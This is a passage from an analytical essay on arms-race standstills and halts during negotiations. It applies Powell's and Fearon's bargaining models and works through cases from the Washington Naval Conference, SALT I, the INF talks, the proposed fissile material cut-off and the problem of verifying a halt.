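With a one-year limit on the halt, the follower gets almost as good a deal as it would have got by catching up first. The parties have to believe in the deadline, though. If they expect to renew the halt each year, they will bargain as if it were permanent. The follower must also be able to resume its build-up when the halt ends.

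### Why a follower might accept less

The follower's growth strengthens its bargaining position by improving the payoffs it would receive without a deal. But growth can also frighten the leader into refusing every deal. In that case, the follower may do better by slowing down, even though the resulting terms will favour the leader.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Both could do better by dividing the whole in proportion to their chances of winning. States sometimes fail to do this because they misjudge each other, but they can also fail when both know everything relevant. Fearon had shown in 1995 how the commitment problem can cause a preventive war, in which a state attacks a rising rival while its own chances are still good because the rival cannot bind itself to today's terms.

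Powell gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down for this reason. Let state 1 be rising and state 2 declining. *B* is the value today of everything they have to divide, now and in the future. *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are the amounts that each could secure for itself by force at time *t*, and *δ* is the weight that both put on next period's payoffs. No deal can prevent the use of force if

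*δM*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side is how much the rising state's power will grow by the next period, and the right side is the surplus the two states preserve by not fighting.

Suppose the states divide 100 every year and value next year's share at nine-tenths of this year's. The whole stream is worth 1,000 today. A war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. The leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 560 to the leader and 240 to the follower. Peace preserves the surplus of 200 that war would destroy.

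If the follower's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 70 per cent within a year, it will then be able to secure 560 by force, which is worth 504 today. The shift is 504 minus 240, or 264. This is larger than the surplus, so the leader attacks. The follower can hand over all 100 this year, but after that it can credibly promise only what it couldn't take back by fighting, which is worth 396 today. Its best credible offer is therefore 496, which is less than the 560 the leader expects from war.

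If the same change takes four years, the follower's chance rises by ten points a year, and no single year's shift comes near 200. If the follower waited until it reached full strength and then fought, it would expect about 367 in today's values, so it can credibly leave the leader as much as 633. Any deal worth between 560 and 633 to the leader therefore satisfies both sides. The follower gets the smaller share, between 367 and 440, but it would have got only 240 from the war that its faster growth provoked.

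A standstill followed by the original one-year jump would just delay the leader's attack, because the leader would face the same choice when the halt ended. The halt helps only if the parties use it to agree on a slower build-up or a lower final level.

For very patient states, the final level matters more than the pace. Powell shows that as states put more weight on the future, Fearon's case of a single shift leads to war if

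*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*

where *Δ* is the rise in the follower's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the total that war destroys. With a fifth destroyed, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A rise of 40 points leads to war, and spreading it over a few years will not reassure a leader that cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. A treaty that held the rise to 20 points would work. The follower could then leave the leader up to 60 a year, compared with the 56 that the leader could expect on average from fighting.

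By the same formula, if war would destroy half of what is at stake, the follower's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points before the leader would attack, which is impossible. Fear of a preventive war is therefore a poor reason to stop a build-up between two countries that can already devastate each other. The argument for a halt is much stronger while the leader can still strike without suffering much in return. But the leader also has a motive to exaggerate its willingness to attack, because a follower that believes the threat may agree to stay behind.

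Powell's article gives another reason for a leader to attack, one that doesn't depend on the balance shifting. The cost of deterring a rival forever may exceed the expected cost of eliminating the threat, a possibility that most models of war leave out because they treat weapons as free. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Dwight Eisenhower raised this possibility in a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He feared that the expense of staying ahead indefinitely would lead the United States to war or to some kind of dictatorship. A standstill that saves both sides the cost of new weapons weakens this motive, whoever is ahead.

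Agreeing to a halt is a concession if it leaves the follower weaker in the next round of talks, and the leader may exploit that by asking for more. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this process with two states that bargain over territory, where any land a state gains improves its chances in a later war. Fearon found that the weaker state would make a series of small concessions rather than fight at once to prevent further losses, provided that each transfer changed the military odds only slightly.

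How far the concessions go depends on how much each piece of territory affects the odds of winning a war. If the effect is small, the concessions stop at a stable and roughly equal division. If it is large, the state that starts out weaker can lose nearly everything. In a standstill, the equivalent would be for a follower to accept a short halt, then an extension, then a ceiling. The follower has little to fear if a modest lead brings little military advantage, but much more if such a lead is decisive.

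War can again occur in Fearon's model if a small concession causes a sudden jump in the odds, for example by giving an army control of a mountain pass. Fearon and Powell differ over how large the jump must be. Fearon assumes that war causes a one-time loss, which hardly matters to states that care enough about the future, so any jump may be enough. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of everything at stake. The jump must then be at least *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), or 25 points in the example above, and he considers jumps of that size less plausible.

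A leader may also try to slow its rival without an agreement. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) cites a model by Schram in which a declining power starts low-level conflicts to hold back a rising one. In Liu and Wen's own model, the rising power keeps trade barriers that hurt its economy, because a smaller market gives the declining power less to win in a trade war. The barriers don't change the shift in power, but the rising power accepts this loss to avoid a larger one, much as a follower might accept a halt. An agreed halt would usually do less damage than sabotage or border clashes, and the follower can at least bargain over its terms.

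### The Washington Conference, 1921–22

At the end of the First World War, Britain had the world's largest fleet, but the United States was building to overtake it. The American programme of 1916 called for sixteen new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a navy. By the autumn of 1921, the yards had finished one and were working on the other fifteen. Japan, the third naval power, also had an ambitious programme and was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy.

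The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference on naval limits in Washington on 12 November 1921. His audience included the entire US Congress and some four hundred journalists, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). Most of them expected a formality, but Hughes declared that the competition in armaments "must stop" and said how many ships each country should scrap. The 66 ships had a combined tonnage of 1,878,043, The Tampa Times reported that day.

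Under his plan, the three countries would build no capital ships for ten years. The Spectator (1921) reported that Britain would keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10. When they began replacing old ships, Britain and the United States could each have up to 500,000 tons and Japan 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Hughes based the plan on a few general principles, among them regard for the countries' existing naval strength, according to the New Zealand newspaper report *Disarmament*. To apply this principle, the delegates had to decide which ships counted as existing. The American experts counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them. Because so many American ships were under construction, this raised the American total and put Japan at about 60 per cent of it. Japanese experts proposed other methods that gave Japan a higher percentage.

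Japan wanted a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one. Its naval planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70 per cent, and 1.67 times as large at 60 per cent. If the planners were right, the ten points between 60 and 70 per cent would change Japan's chances far more than ten points elsewhere on the scale, rather like the mountain pass in Fearon's model.

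The battleship Mutsu became the centre of the dispute. Hughes had put it on the list of ships to scrap, saying it was unfinished. The Japanese replied that the navy had commissioned it in October. The ship was also popular in Japan, where public donations had paid for part of it. Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up an older ship. To preserve the ratio, the other powers let the United States finish two of its new battleships and Britain build two. The final limits were 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, so the ratio remained 5:5:3.

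Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 per cent over the objections of his chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications to most of their bases in the western Pacific. This made an attack on Japan harder to mount, which gave Japan some of the security it had sought through more tonnage.

The Anglo-American terms fit the theory well. They reflected the expected balance of capital ships more than the existing one. Britain had more ships and was to keep more at first, but it conceded eventual equality to the United States. The obvious explanation is the fifteen American ships under construction, which would have carried the United States past Britain if Congress had paid for them. Congress might have refused, and Britain had other reasons to settle, including its war debts and a wish for good relations with Washington.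 Even so, the United States obtained parity by giving up ships it had not finished.

Japan, by contrast, was behind the United States, and the American programme would probably have widened the gap. Katō Tomosaburō thought that Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. Many of his officers resented the 5:3 ratio as a mark of inferiority, but without a treaty Japan might well have fallen below 60 per cent of American strength. As in the 100-to-divide example, its disagreement payoff was getting worse, so a halt protected its share.

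American codebreaking complicates this reading. During the conference the Americans were deciphering telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation, and by early December Hughes's side knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent if it had to. Without that knowledge, the Americans might have conceded a little more. The simplest form of the theory assumes that both sides know each other's limits, but at Washington only the Americans knew the other side's.

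The halt in shipbuilding was part of the agreement, not a condition for talks. The Tampa Times reported that under the plan, the navies would reach their reduced size within three months of an agreement. Until then the yards could keep building, and the United States launched the battleship West Virginia a week after Hughes's speech. The powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. The official record in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), shows that they did not deposit their ratifications until August 1923.

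The conference therefore cannot show how a standstill during negotiations would have changed the terms, but it does show how much unfinished ships can help a negotiator while work on them continues. If the Americans had stopped building a year earlier, they would still have had the hulls, but Britain would have had more reason to doubt that Congress would vote the money to start again, and parity might have been harder to get. For Japan, an earlier halt would have fixed the count of ships before the Mutsu was ready, but it would also have stopped work on the American ships whose progress lowered Japan's share.

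## What is halted: launchers, warheads, tests and materials

The Washington treaty stopped work on battleships but set no limit on the number of cruisers, and in the 1920s the naval powers competed in cruisers instead. A halt preserves the balance only in the things it covers. Money, engineers and factories can move to whatever it leaves out, where the side that is behind may narrow the gap or the leader may widen it.

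The two taxi firms would face the same problem. North has 60 cabs and South has 40, all with four seats, so North can carry 240 passengers and South 160. They agree not to add cabs, but they set no limit on the size of each cab. If South replaces its whole fleet with eight-seat minibuses, it can carry 320 passengers without breaking the agreement. If only North does so, it can carry 480. When only numbers are limited, the firms compete on quality instead, and the firm with the larger fleet may not be the one that can improve its fleet faster.

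### What a halt can cover

A new missile passes through testing, production and deployment, and a halt can apply at any of these stages. According to the National Academies, supporters of the comprehensive freeze wanted to ban tests because they thought neither side could make significant advances without them. A test ban would favour the side with the better proven designs, which it could keep in service while the other side's new missile remained at the design stage.

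A ban on test flights would also gradually reduce both sides' confidence in the missiles they already had. This matters most to a country planning to strike first, because it needs to destroy nearly all of its opponent's missiles at once. A country that only wants to retaliate can tolerate more failures, so a follower with a small force might benefit from a test ban even if its designs were worse.

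A halt that applies only to deployment lets both sides go on developing and storing weapons. It does not constrain a side whose next missile will not be ready for two years, but it stops a side that is already deploying missiles. Extending the halt to production or preparations can reverse the effect.

Some equipment is hard to categorize, such as the many aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. The freeze campaigners considered allowing new ones only in a conventional version, allowing them only as replacements for old ones, or leaving out the aircraft and controlling their nuclear warheads. The last option would have let a country with a strong aircraft industry keep building bombers, with the warhead limit as the only restriction on their nuclear use.

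| What both sides stop | What they can still do | Who tends to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding launchers | Improve missiles and add warheads to them | The side that can improve its weapons faster |
| Testing new designs | Keep and build proven designs | The side with the better proven designs |
| Deploying weapons | Develop and store them | The side that is not yet ready to deploy |
| Making nuclear material | Turn existing material into warheads | The side with the larger stock |
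| Adding offensive missiles | Build defences against them | The side that is better at defence |

These are only tendencies, since the effect also depends on the baseline path.

### The Interim Agreement of 1972

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, one result of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It was a partial standstill during negotiations, meant to last five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. The State Department, in its letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, called it "limited in scope and time".

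Under the text reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), neither side could start building additional fixed land-based launchers for ICBMs after 1 July 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the unequal numbers that resulted:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
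| Submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The United States could reach 710 submarine launchers only by retiring 54 old ICBM launchers, and the Soviet Union had to dismantle an old launcher for each submarine launcher it added above 740 (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). If the Soviet Union dismantled only ICBM launchers, the totals would remain at 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a gap of 648.

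The United States was behind in launchers. It had not added any since 1967, while the Soviet Union had been building rapidly. The gap would probably have widened without the agreement, so the halt helped the United States in this category.

The agreement did not limit warheads. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States deployed them on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of the superpowers' strategic arms talks. The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM with MIRVs in 1974 and its first submarine missile with them in 1979. The United States had little reason to mind a halt to launchers because it could still add warheads to the ones it had.

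Both sides added strategic warheads between 1972 and 1977, though counts vary with what they include. On one common American count, which included bombs and missiles carried by aircraft, the United States went from about 5,700 warheads to about 8,500, and the Soviet Union from about 2,500 to about 4,000. The American lead grew from about 3,200 warheads to about 4,500, even though the ratio fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.1.

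MIRVs also made the frozen launchers more vulnerable. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to fire all 100 missiles to destroy 50 of its opponent's. With three per missile, it could attack all 100 silos with 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve. The defender could normally respond by building more silos, but a freeze on launchers prevents that. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped develop the theory of arms control, recognised that the Interim Agreement made this problem worse.

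The danger was greater for the Soviet Union because it relied more on silos. By 1980, American officials estimated that it had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 per cent on submarines. The United States had 24 per cent on ICBMs and 50 per cent on submarines, where they were much harder to find. A Soviet lead of several hundred launchers was worth less than it appeared if the United States could destroy many of them.

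But the Soviet Union's frozen lead in launchers would become more valuable once it had MIRVs too. Suppose all 1,054 American ICBMs carried three warheads and all 1,618 Soviet ones carried one. The United States would have 3,162 ICBM warheads to the Soviet Union's 1,618. If the Soviet Union then put three on each of its own missiles, it would have 4,854, a lead of 1,692. This example is simplified, because neither side converted its whole force and Soviet missiles could often carry more than three warheads. But the effect worried American officials, who warned in February 1974 that a Soviet lead in missile numbers and payload that had been "strategically meaningless" could now allow an attack on American nuclear forces.

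Some American officials had sought limits on MIRVs, including Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to SALT I. Others, whom *Negotiating Primacy* calls "competitive arms controllers", wanted to preserve American leads in advanced technology as far as possible. Their approach worked at first because the Soviet Union was several years behind, but this advantage was temporary, while the limits on launchers applied for the full term.

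The word "fixed" left another gap by excluding mobile ICBMs, which American negotiators wanted to ban because they are hard to count. They failed to get a ban and issued a statement that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but the statement did not bind the Soviet Union. In later years the American lead in MIRVs helped make Soviet silos more vulnerable. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to develop the mobile Topol missile, which an attacker would have trouble finding.

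### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal launcher numbers. In September 1972 Congress adopted his amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. In it, Congress urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not change the existing numbers, but it showed both governments that another unequal agreement would have trouble in the Senate.

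In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met in Vladivostok and agreed that each side could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The total now included heavy bombers. The United States had several hundred more heavy bombers than the Soviet Union, so the Soviet lead was much smaller than in a count of missile launchers alone.

American bombers, the American lead in MIRVs and Jackson all helped the United States get equal numbers. The Soviet negotiators also gave up their attempt to count American aircraft based in Europe and elsewhere that could carry nuclear weapons to Soviet territory. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but the unequal standstill did not prevent equality in the next agreement.

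The negotiators also tried to close some of the gaps left in 1972. The contents page of the Ford Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists separate articles on the overall total, MIRVs, modernisation, and non-circumvention. But the Vladivostok limit applied to missiles with MIRVs, not to the number of warheads on them, so a large missile with ten warheads counted the same as a smaller one with three.

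One inequality from 1972 did survive into the SALT II treaty of 1979. The Interim Agreement prohibited both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, when the Soviet Union already had heavy missiles and the United States had no modern equivalent. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union alone kept the right to 308 heavy launchers, while the United States protected programmes it cared about more, such as its Trident submarine missile and cruise missiles.

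The gap in heavy missiles was thus entrenched in the sense that it became part of the final terms. The overall Soviet lead in launchers was not entrenched in this sense, because the negotiators did not carry it into the new ceilings. That lead persisted during the talks, but it was probably smaller than it would have been without the halt. The Soviet Union was behind in warheads in 1972, and nothing in the agreement prevented it from catching up.

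Critics of SALT thought the Soviet heavy missiles mattered more than equal totals did. Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, warned that the Soviet advantage in payload could leave American ICBMs open to attack. This was a fair objection to the limits as written, but the United States had chosen not to build heavy missiles and kept most of its warheads outside its ICBM force. It lost something by the ban only if it would otherwise have built heavy missiles, and there is little sign that it would have.

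### A halt for some missiles in Europe

The limits of the 1970s mostly left out medium-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20 had a range of 5,000 kilometres, just below the 5,500 at which SALT II began to count a missile as intercontinental. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in 1977 that while SALT made the superpowers equal in strategic weapons, the Soviet advantage in Europe was growing. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) describes how this concern led NATO to decide in December 1979 to prepare American missiles for deployment in Europe while seeking negotiations.

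The Soviet Union proposed a halt several times before those missiles arrived. Brezhnev's March 1981 proposal, set out in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*, would have frozen the quantity and quality of medium-range nuclear forces in Europe, including American aircraft based there. Both sides would also have had to stop all preparations for deploying new weapons. The United States would therefore have had to stop its Pershing II and cruise missile programmes before either had put a missile in Europe.

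When Brezhnev announced his unilateral moratorium in March 1982, he said he wanted to set a good example and reach a fair agreement on deep cuts, according to the East German party journal Neuer Weg (1982). An analyst in London told NZPA-Reuter that the move contained some propaganda but that the Soviets also seemed "desperately concerned that things may come apart". According to the White House statement in the Reagan Library (1982), the SS-20s already in place carried 900 warheads, and the Soviets had prepared sites for more SS-20s on both sides of the Urals.

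The condition about preparations did most to favour the Soviet side. The Press' *SS20 spread 'halted'* (1982) reported that the State Department had said in February that SS-20 deployment was continuing at about one missile a week. At that rate the Soviet Union would have added about 90 missiles, with 270 warheads, before NATO's deployments began at the end of 1983. A halt to deployments everywhere would have prevented this without stopping any NATO deployments during those months. But if NATO also had to stop preparing, every month of the halt could delay its own deployment by a month.

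Brezhnev's halt exempted Asia, and Bohlen and colleagues record that new SS-20 deployments continued throughout the negotiations. A year later, in his *Address on Defense and National Security* as printed in the Los Angeles Times, Reagan said that Soviet warheads on medium-range missiles had risen from over 800 at the end of 1979 to more than 1,200 by August 1982, despite the promised freeze. His figures do not show how many were added after the promise, and much of the increase came before it. The SS-20s alone already accounted for 900 warheads in March 1982, and the older Soviet missiles carried one each.

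The two sides also disagreed about which weapons to compare, and each in effect chose a count that supported its position on the halt. An American strategy paper in the Reagan Library predicted that Soviet negotiators would say rough equality already existed in Europe and that the SS-20 was comparable to British and French systems. On that count, NATO was not behind, and the new American missiles would upset a balance. The United States counted only American and Soviet missiles, which gave the Soviet Union a lead of hundreds to none.

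Equal numbers of launchers could still carry unequal numbers of warheads. In 1982 Nitze, now the chief American negotiator, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed a compromise while walking in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each American cruise missile launcher carried four warheads and each Soviet SS-20 carried three, so the United States would have had 300 warheads and the Soviet Union 225. In return, the United States would have given up the Pershing II, which was much faster than the cruise missiles it would keep. Neither government accepted the deal.

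In the autumn of 1983 the Soviets offered to cut their warheads by 572 if NATO cancelled all 572 of its missiles. Reagan put the Soviet total at 1,200, so by his figure the offer would have left the Soviet Union with more than 600 warheads against no American ones. When the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany that November, the Soviet delegation walked out.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, tried another moratorium in April 1985. He halted SS-20 deployment in Europe until November and said he would extend the halt only if the United States stopped deploying too (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Reagan refused because this would preserve a ten-to-one Soviet advantage in warheads, the newspaper reported the same day. American missiles had begun to arrive by then, but so few that stopping would have left most of the gap in place.

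The final terms were much better for NATO than any of these proposals. Gorbachev stopped asking for compensation for British and French weapons, then accepted equal limits, and finally agreed to eliminate all the missiles. The treaty he and Reagan signed in December 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States to destroy 846, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. It also banned production and flight-testing, so neither side could keep a new missile ready in storage. It applied worldwide and covered shorter-range missiles that could have threatened many of the same European targets.

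NATO's refusal of the standstill was only part of the reason it got zero. Bohlen and colleagues think deployment was essential, because once the Soviets saw that the American missiles were coming, they preferred to give up their own rather than face the American ones and approve them in a treaty. But Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the military, and Reagan had become more interested in reductions. The Soviet Union could also give up the SS-20 because its strategic missiles remained as insurance against Britain, France and China. The treaty eliminated a class of missiles, but Western Europe was still within range of others.

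### Offensive arms frozen, defences banned

Defences complicate a halt because their value depends on how many warheads they have to stop. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can destroy 800 of them in a first strike. If the rival's defences can stop 150 of the 200 left for retaliation, only 50 get through. The same defences would make little difference against the full force, since 850 warheads would still arrive, so they are much more useful to a country that strikes first.

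For this reason, many arms control theorists regarded missile defences as dangerous even though they are not offensive weapons. If both sides stop adding missiles but one continues to build defences, that side may gain an advantage without changing its frozen forces. In 1982, critics of the comprehensive freeze made a version of this argument about Soviet air defences.

By 1985 the United States was working on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed space-based missile defence that newspapers called Star Wars. Soviet negotiators asked for moratoria on long-range and medium-range offensive weapons, and for a ban on research, testing and deployment of the American defences. In a speech on 1 May, Nitze accused them of wanting to freeze a Soviet advantage in offensive missiles and stop the United States from using its superior technology in defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Aim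 to Lock In Arms Edge* reports that he thought they were "pleased with the current strategic situation", particularly their ability to attack American nuclear forces quickly.

His charge was plausible. As in 1982, a freeze would have stopped American weapons that were not yet deployed, and the proposed ban would also have stopped the United States in a field where it expected to do well. The White House had already complained in May 1982, when Brezhnev proposed a freeze on strategic arms, that this would "codify existing Soviet military advantages", according to another statement in the Reagan Library.

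Soviet leaders found the balance much less comfortable. *Negotiating Primacy* describes long-standing Soviet fears that American MIRVs would destroy the silos on which the Soviet deterrent depended. The Americans had estimated that as many as 650 Soviet ICBMs could survive a first strike. By 1979 the Soviets had reinforced their silos only enough for about 300 to survive, and more accurate American missiles were coming. Soviet leaders feared they would be unable to retaliate if the United States also had a defence that could stop the surviving missiles.

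The Soviets had another reason to want limits on defences. In 1967 a Soviet scientific committee concluded that a national missile defence was not feasible and ended a project to build one. This helped persuade Moscow to accept the ABM Treaty, which the superpowers signed alongside the Interim Agreement. So the Soviet wish for a ban was more than an improvised response to Reagan's programme. Still, a country that thinks it cannot build a useful defence loses less by banning one, so Nitze was right that the United States would give up more.

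The gains each side expected help explain both the Soviet package and his criticism of it. Each side called its own plan stabilising. Moscow wanted to halt the American offensive and defensive programmes that it thought would worsen its position. Washington wanted to cut the Soviet heavy missiles it feared most while continuing its own modernisation and defence research.

Nitze wanted to do more than keep the American programmes going. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of him, says that he sought a deal connected to a gradual transition from offensive weapons to defences. Some officials around the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, suspected him of wanting to trade the defence programme away. Such a trade could have secured cuts in Soviet missiles in exchange for work that a standstill would have stopped.

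The START I treaty of 1991 reduced offensive forces on both sides. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that it most tightly restricted the Soviet weapons that worried Washington and left much advanced American technology relatively unrestricted. Many other scholars see the treaty as a more balanced attempt to make both countries safer. If *Negotiating Primacy* is right, the United States got better terms by refusing the freeze the Soviets proposed, though the Soviet Union's economic and political decline makes it hard to say how much the refusal contributed.

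### Fissile material: a halt to the flow

A country can also stop making the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that its warheads need. The National Academies trace proposals for such a cut-off to letters between President Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union included a cut-off in the comprehensive freeze it proposed at the United Nations in 1983.

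A cut-off stops the production of new material but does not limit the use of existing stocks. Suppose the leader has enough material for 1,000 warheads in total and has built 600, while the follower has enough for 400 and has built 300. Under the cut-off, the leader can build another 400 and the follower only 100. The gap can therefore double from 300 to 600 warheads while both sides obey the agreement. To prevent this, they would also have to limit warheads or the material available for them.

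Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so existing stocks would barely shrink during a halt in production. Tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons, has a half-life of about 12 years. If both sides stopped making it, each would have half its stock left after about 12 years and a quarter after 24. The comprehensive freeze would have allowed them to make enough tritium to maintain their existing stocks, because a complete stop would have gradually reduced the number of usable weapons.

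Pakistan now makes the best-known objection to a cut-off in the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning such production. The Conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has prevented the negotiations from starting since 2009. Its diplomats argue that banning only future production would make an imbalance in stocks with India permanent. They want a treaty that also deals with material made before it takes effect.

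Pakistan is particularly concerned about India's nuclear power programme. In 2008 the countries that control most trade in nuclear materials exempted India from some of their rules, which allowed it to import uranium for its civilian reactors. Pakistan argues that this leaves India more of its own uranium for weapons. India also has plutonium from power reactors that international inspectors do not monitor. Estimates of both countries' stocks are uncertain, and which country is ahead depends heavily on whether one counts this plutonium.

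Supporters of a cut-off reply that waiting could make Pakistan's position worse. India has a larger economy and nuclear industry, and could probably produce more weapons material than Pakistan if it chose to. If it did, a cut-off would help Pakistan by stopping the gap from growing. The reply is weaker if India plans to produce little more material for weapons, or if Pakistan is currently adding material faster. Pakistan would then give up a chance to catch up, and its objection would fit the first premise well.

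Another reply is that Pakistan does not need as much material as India to deter an attack. If it already has enough warheads that would survive a first strike, the gap in material may have little military effect. Pakistani officials answer that how much is enough depends on India's missile defences and its much larger conventional forces. Pakistan has also developed short-range nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack, which increases the amount of material officials think it needs.

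The 1995 mandate does not rule out discussing existing stocks, so some governments say Pakistan should let the talks begin and raise the issue there. Pakistan fears that the larger powers would agree on a ban and leave stocks for later, when it would have lost the option of building up its own. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have said they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and they have large stocks from the Cold War, so a cut-off would restrict them less than Pakistan. But a treaty that covered existing stocks would be much harder to negotiate, since governments would have to agree on how much each had made over several decades and how much of it to give up.

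In 2025, thirty years after it adopted the mandate, the Conference again failed to start negotiations. India said it supported a treaty on future production, while Pakistan continued to insist on including existing stocks. Outside analysts believed that both countries were still producing material for weapons.

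## Verification: whether the balance has really stopped moving

India and Pakistan don't publish their stocks of weapons material. If both stopped producing it tomorrow, neither would know exactly how large a gap they had frozen between their stocks, or whether the other had stopped.

To trust a halt, a government has to know how much its rival had at the start and whether the rival is still building. It also has to detect any cheating early enough to respond. It can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. For example, inspectors at a factory gate may be certain that no missile has left since they arrived but have little idea how many left before.

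### Hidden additions

Suppose the leader declares 1,000 missiles, the follower declares 800, and both agree to stop building. The follower secretly adds 50 a year. The leader's intelligence agencies can't be sure that the follower is cheating until it has 150 more than it declared, which takes three years. By then the follower has 950 missiles, and the gap has fallen from 200 to 50.

If the leader cheats at the same rate and the follower's agencies are no better, the leader has 1,150 missiles after three years and the gap is 350. If both cheat, the gap stays at 200. In general the true gap is

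*G* + *x*ₗ − *x*ᶠ

where *G* is the declared gap and *x*ₗ and *x*ᶠ are the numbers that leader and follower have hidden. Weak verification therefore favours whichever side can hide more, and the leader has no special advantage in that. During the Cold War, American officials expected the Soviet Union to be better at it whoever was ahead, because the Soviet government controlled its press and American newspapers were always looking for stories about missile factories.

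Loose monitoring also causes trouble when nobody cheats. Each side knows only that the gap is between 50 and 350, and a cautious government plans for whichever end of that range is worse for it.

The margin of 150 may come from a poor initial count. If the leader believes that the follower has 800 missiles, give or take 150, a later estimate of 900 could reflect new missiles or an error in the first count. An initial count accurate to within 50 would let the leader detect the follower's buildup after one year, when the gap would still be 150.

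How early the leader must detect cheating depends on how fast it can respond. Suppose it needs a year to restart its factories. If it discovers the cheating after three years, the follower can add another 50 missiles during the fourth and draw level before the leader has built any new ones. To stay at least 100 ahead, the leader would have to notice the first 50 hidden missiles, because the follower will add another 50 before the leader's production resumes.

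A short halt during negotiations needs less monitoring than a permanent treaty, since a follower that can hide 50 missiles a year can hide only 25 in six months. This advantage disappears if the parties keep renewing the halt.

Secret missiles also don't help a government negotiate better terms unless it reveals them, which means admitting that it broke the agreement. Undetected cheating is therefore more dangerous in a war or a crisis than in negotiations.

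### What a satellite can count

The superpowers could freeze launcher numbers in 1972 without sending inspectors to each other's bases because missile silos are large, slow to build and fixed in place. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare this agreement with the failed freeze of 1964, for which the United States had demanded inspections, and argue that satellites made the difference. Satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. The 1972 freeze was weak because it let both sides add warheads, and it did so partly because it had to be verifiable by satellite.

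Mobile missiles are harder to count because their crews can move them at night, and warheads are harder still. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had procedures for counting warheads on deployed long-range missiles. Stanford FSI's *Hope for Nuclear Arms Control?* explains that a warhead effectively disappeared from the count once a crew moved it from its missile into storage. To count every warhead, inspectors would probably need equipment at storage sites and perhaps access to them. These are among both countries' most sensitive sites.

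How hard it is to check a halt to production depends on the product. Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large and few, and they make nuclear material slowly. Turning that material into a weapon is a small operation that a government could carry out at any of many military bases and pass off as conventional explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a ban on making the material would need much less intrusive inspection than a ban on turning it into weapons.

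Research usually leaves even less for an outsider to see, particularly when it has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the difficulty governments face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Diplomats had this problem with aircraft between the world wars, because the same factories could make airliners and bombers. Similarly, for land forces, Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on making any motor vehicles would have been much easier to check than a limit on military ones, but governments were unlikely to give up their lorries to make checking easier.

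### When inspection is dangerous

A government that can't see enough from outside can ask to send inspectors. Arming costs both sides money, so both should welcome inspections that let them stop. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why they so often don't. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a government that intends to comply can prove it by opening its territory.

In their main model, one state may arm secretly while the other watches and can respond, either by building weapons of its own or by attacking. For the first state to keep a deal, monitoring has to satisfy

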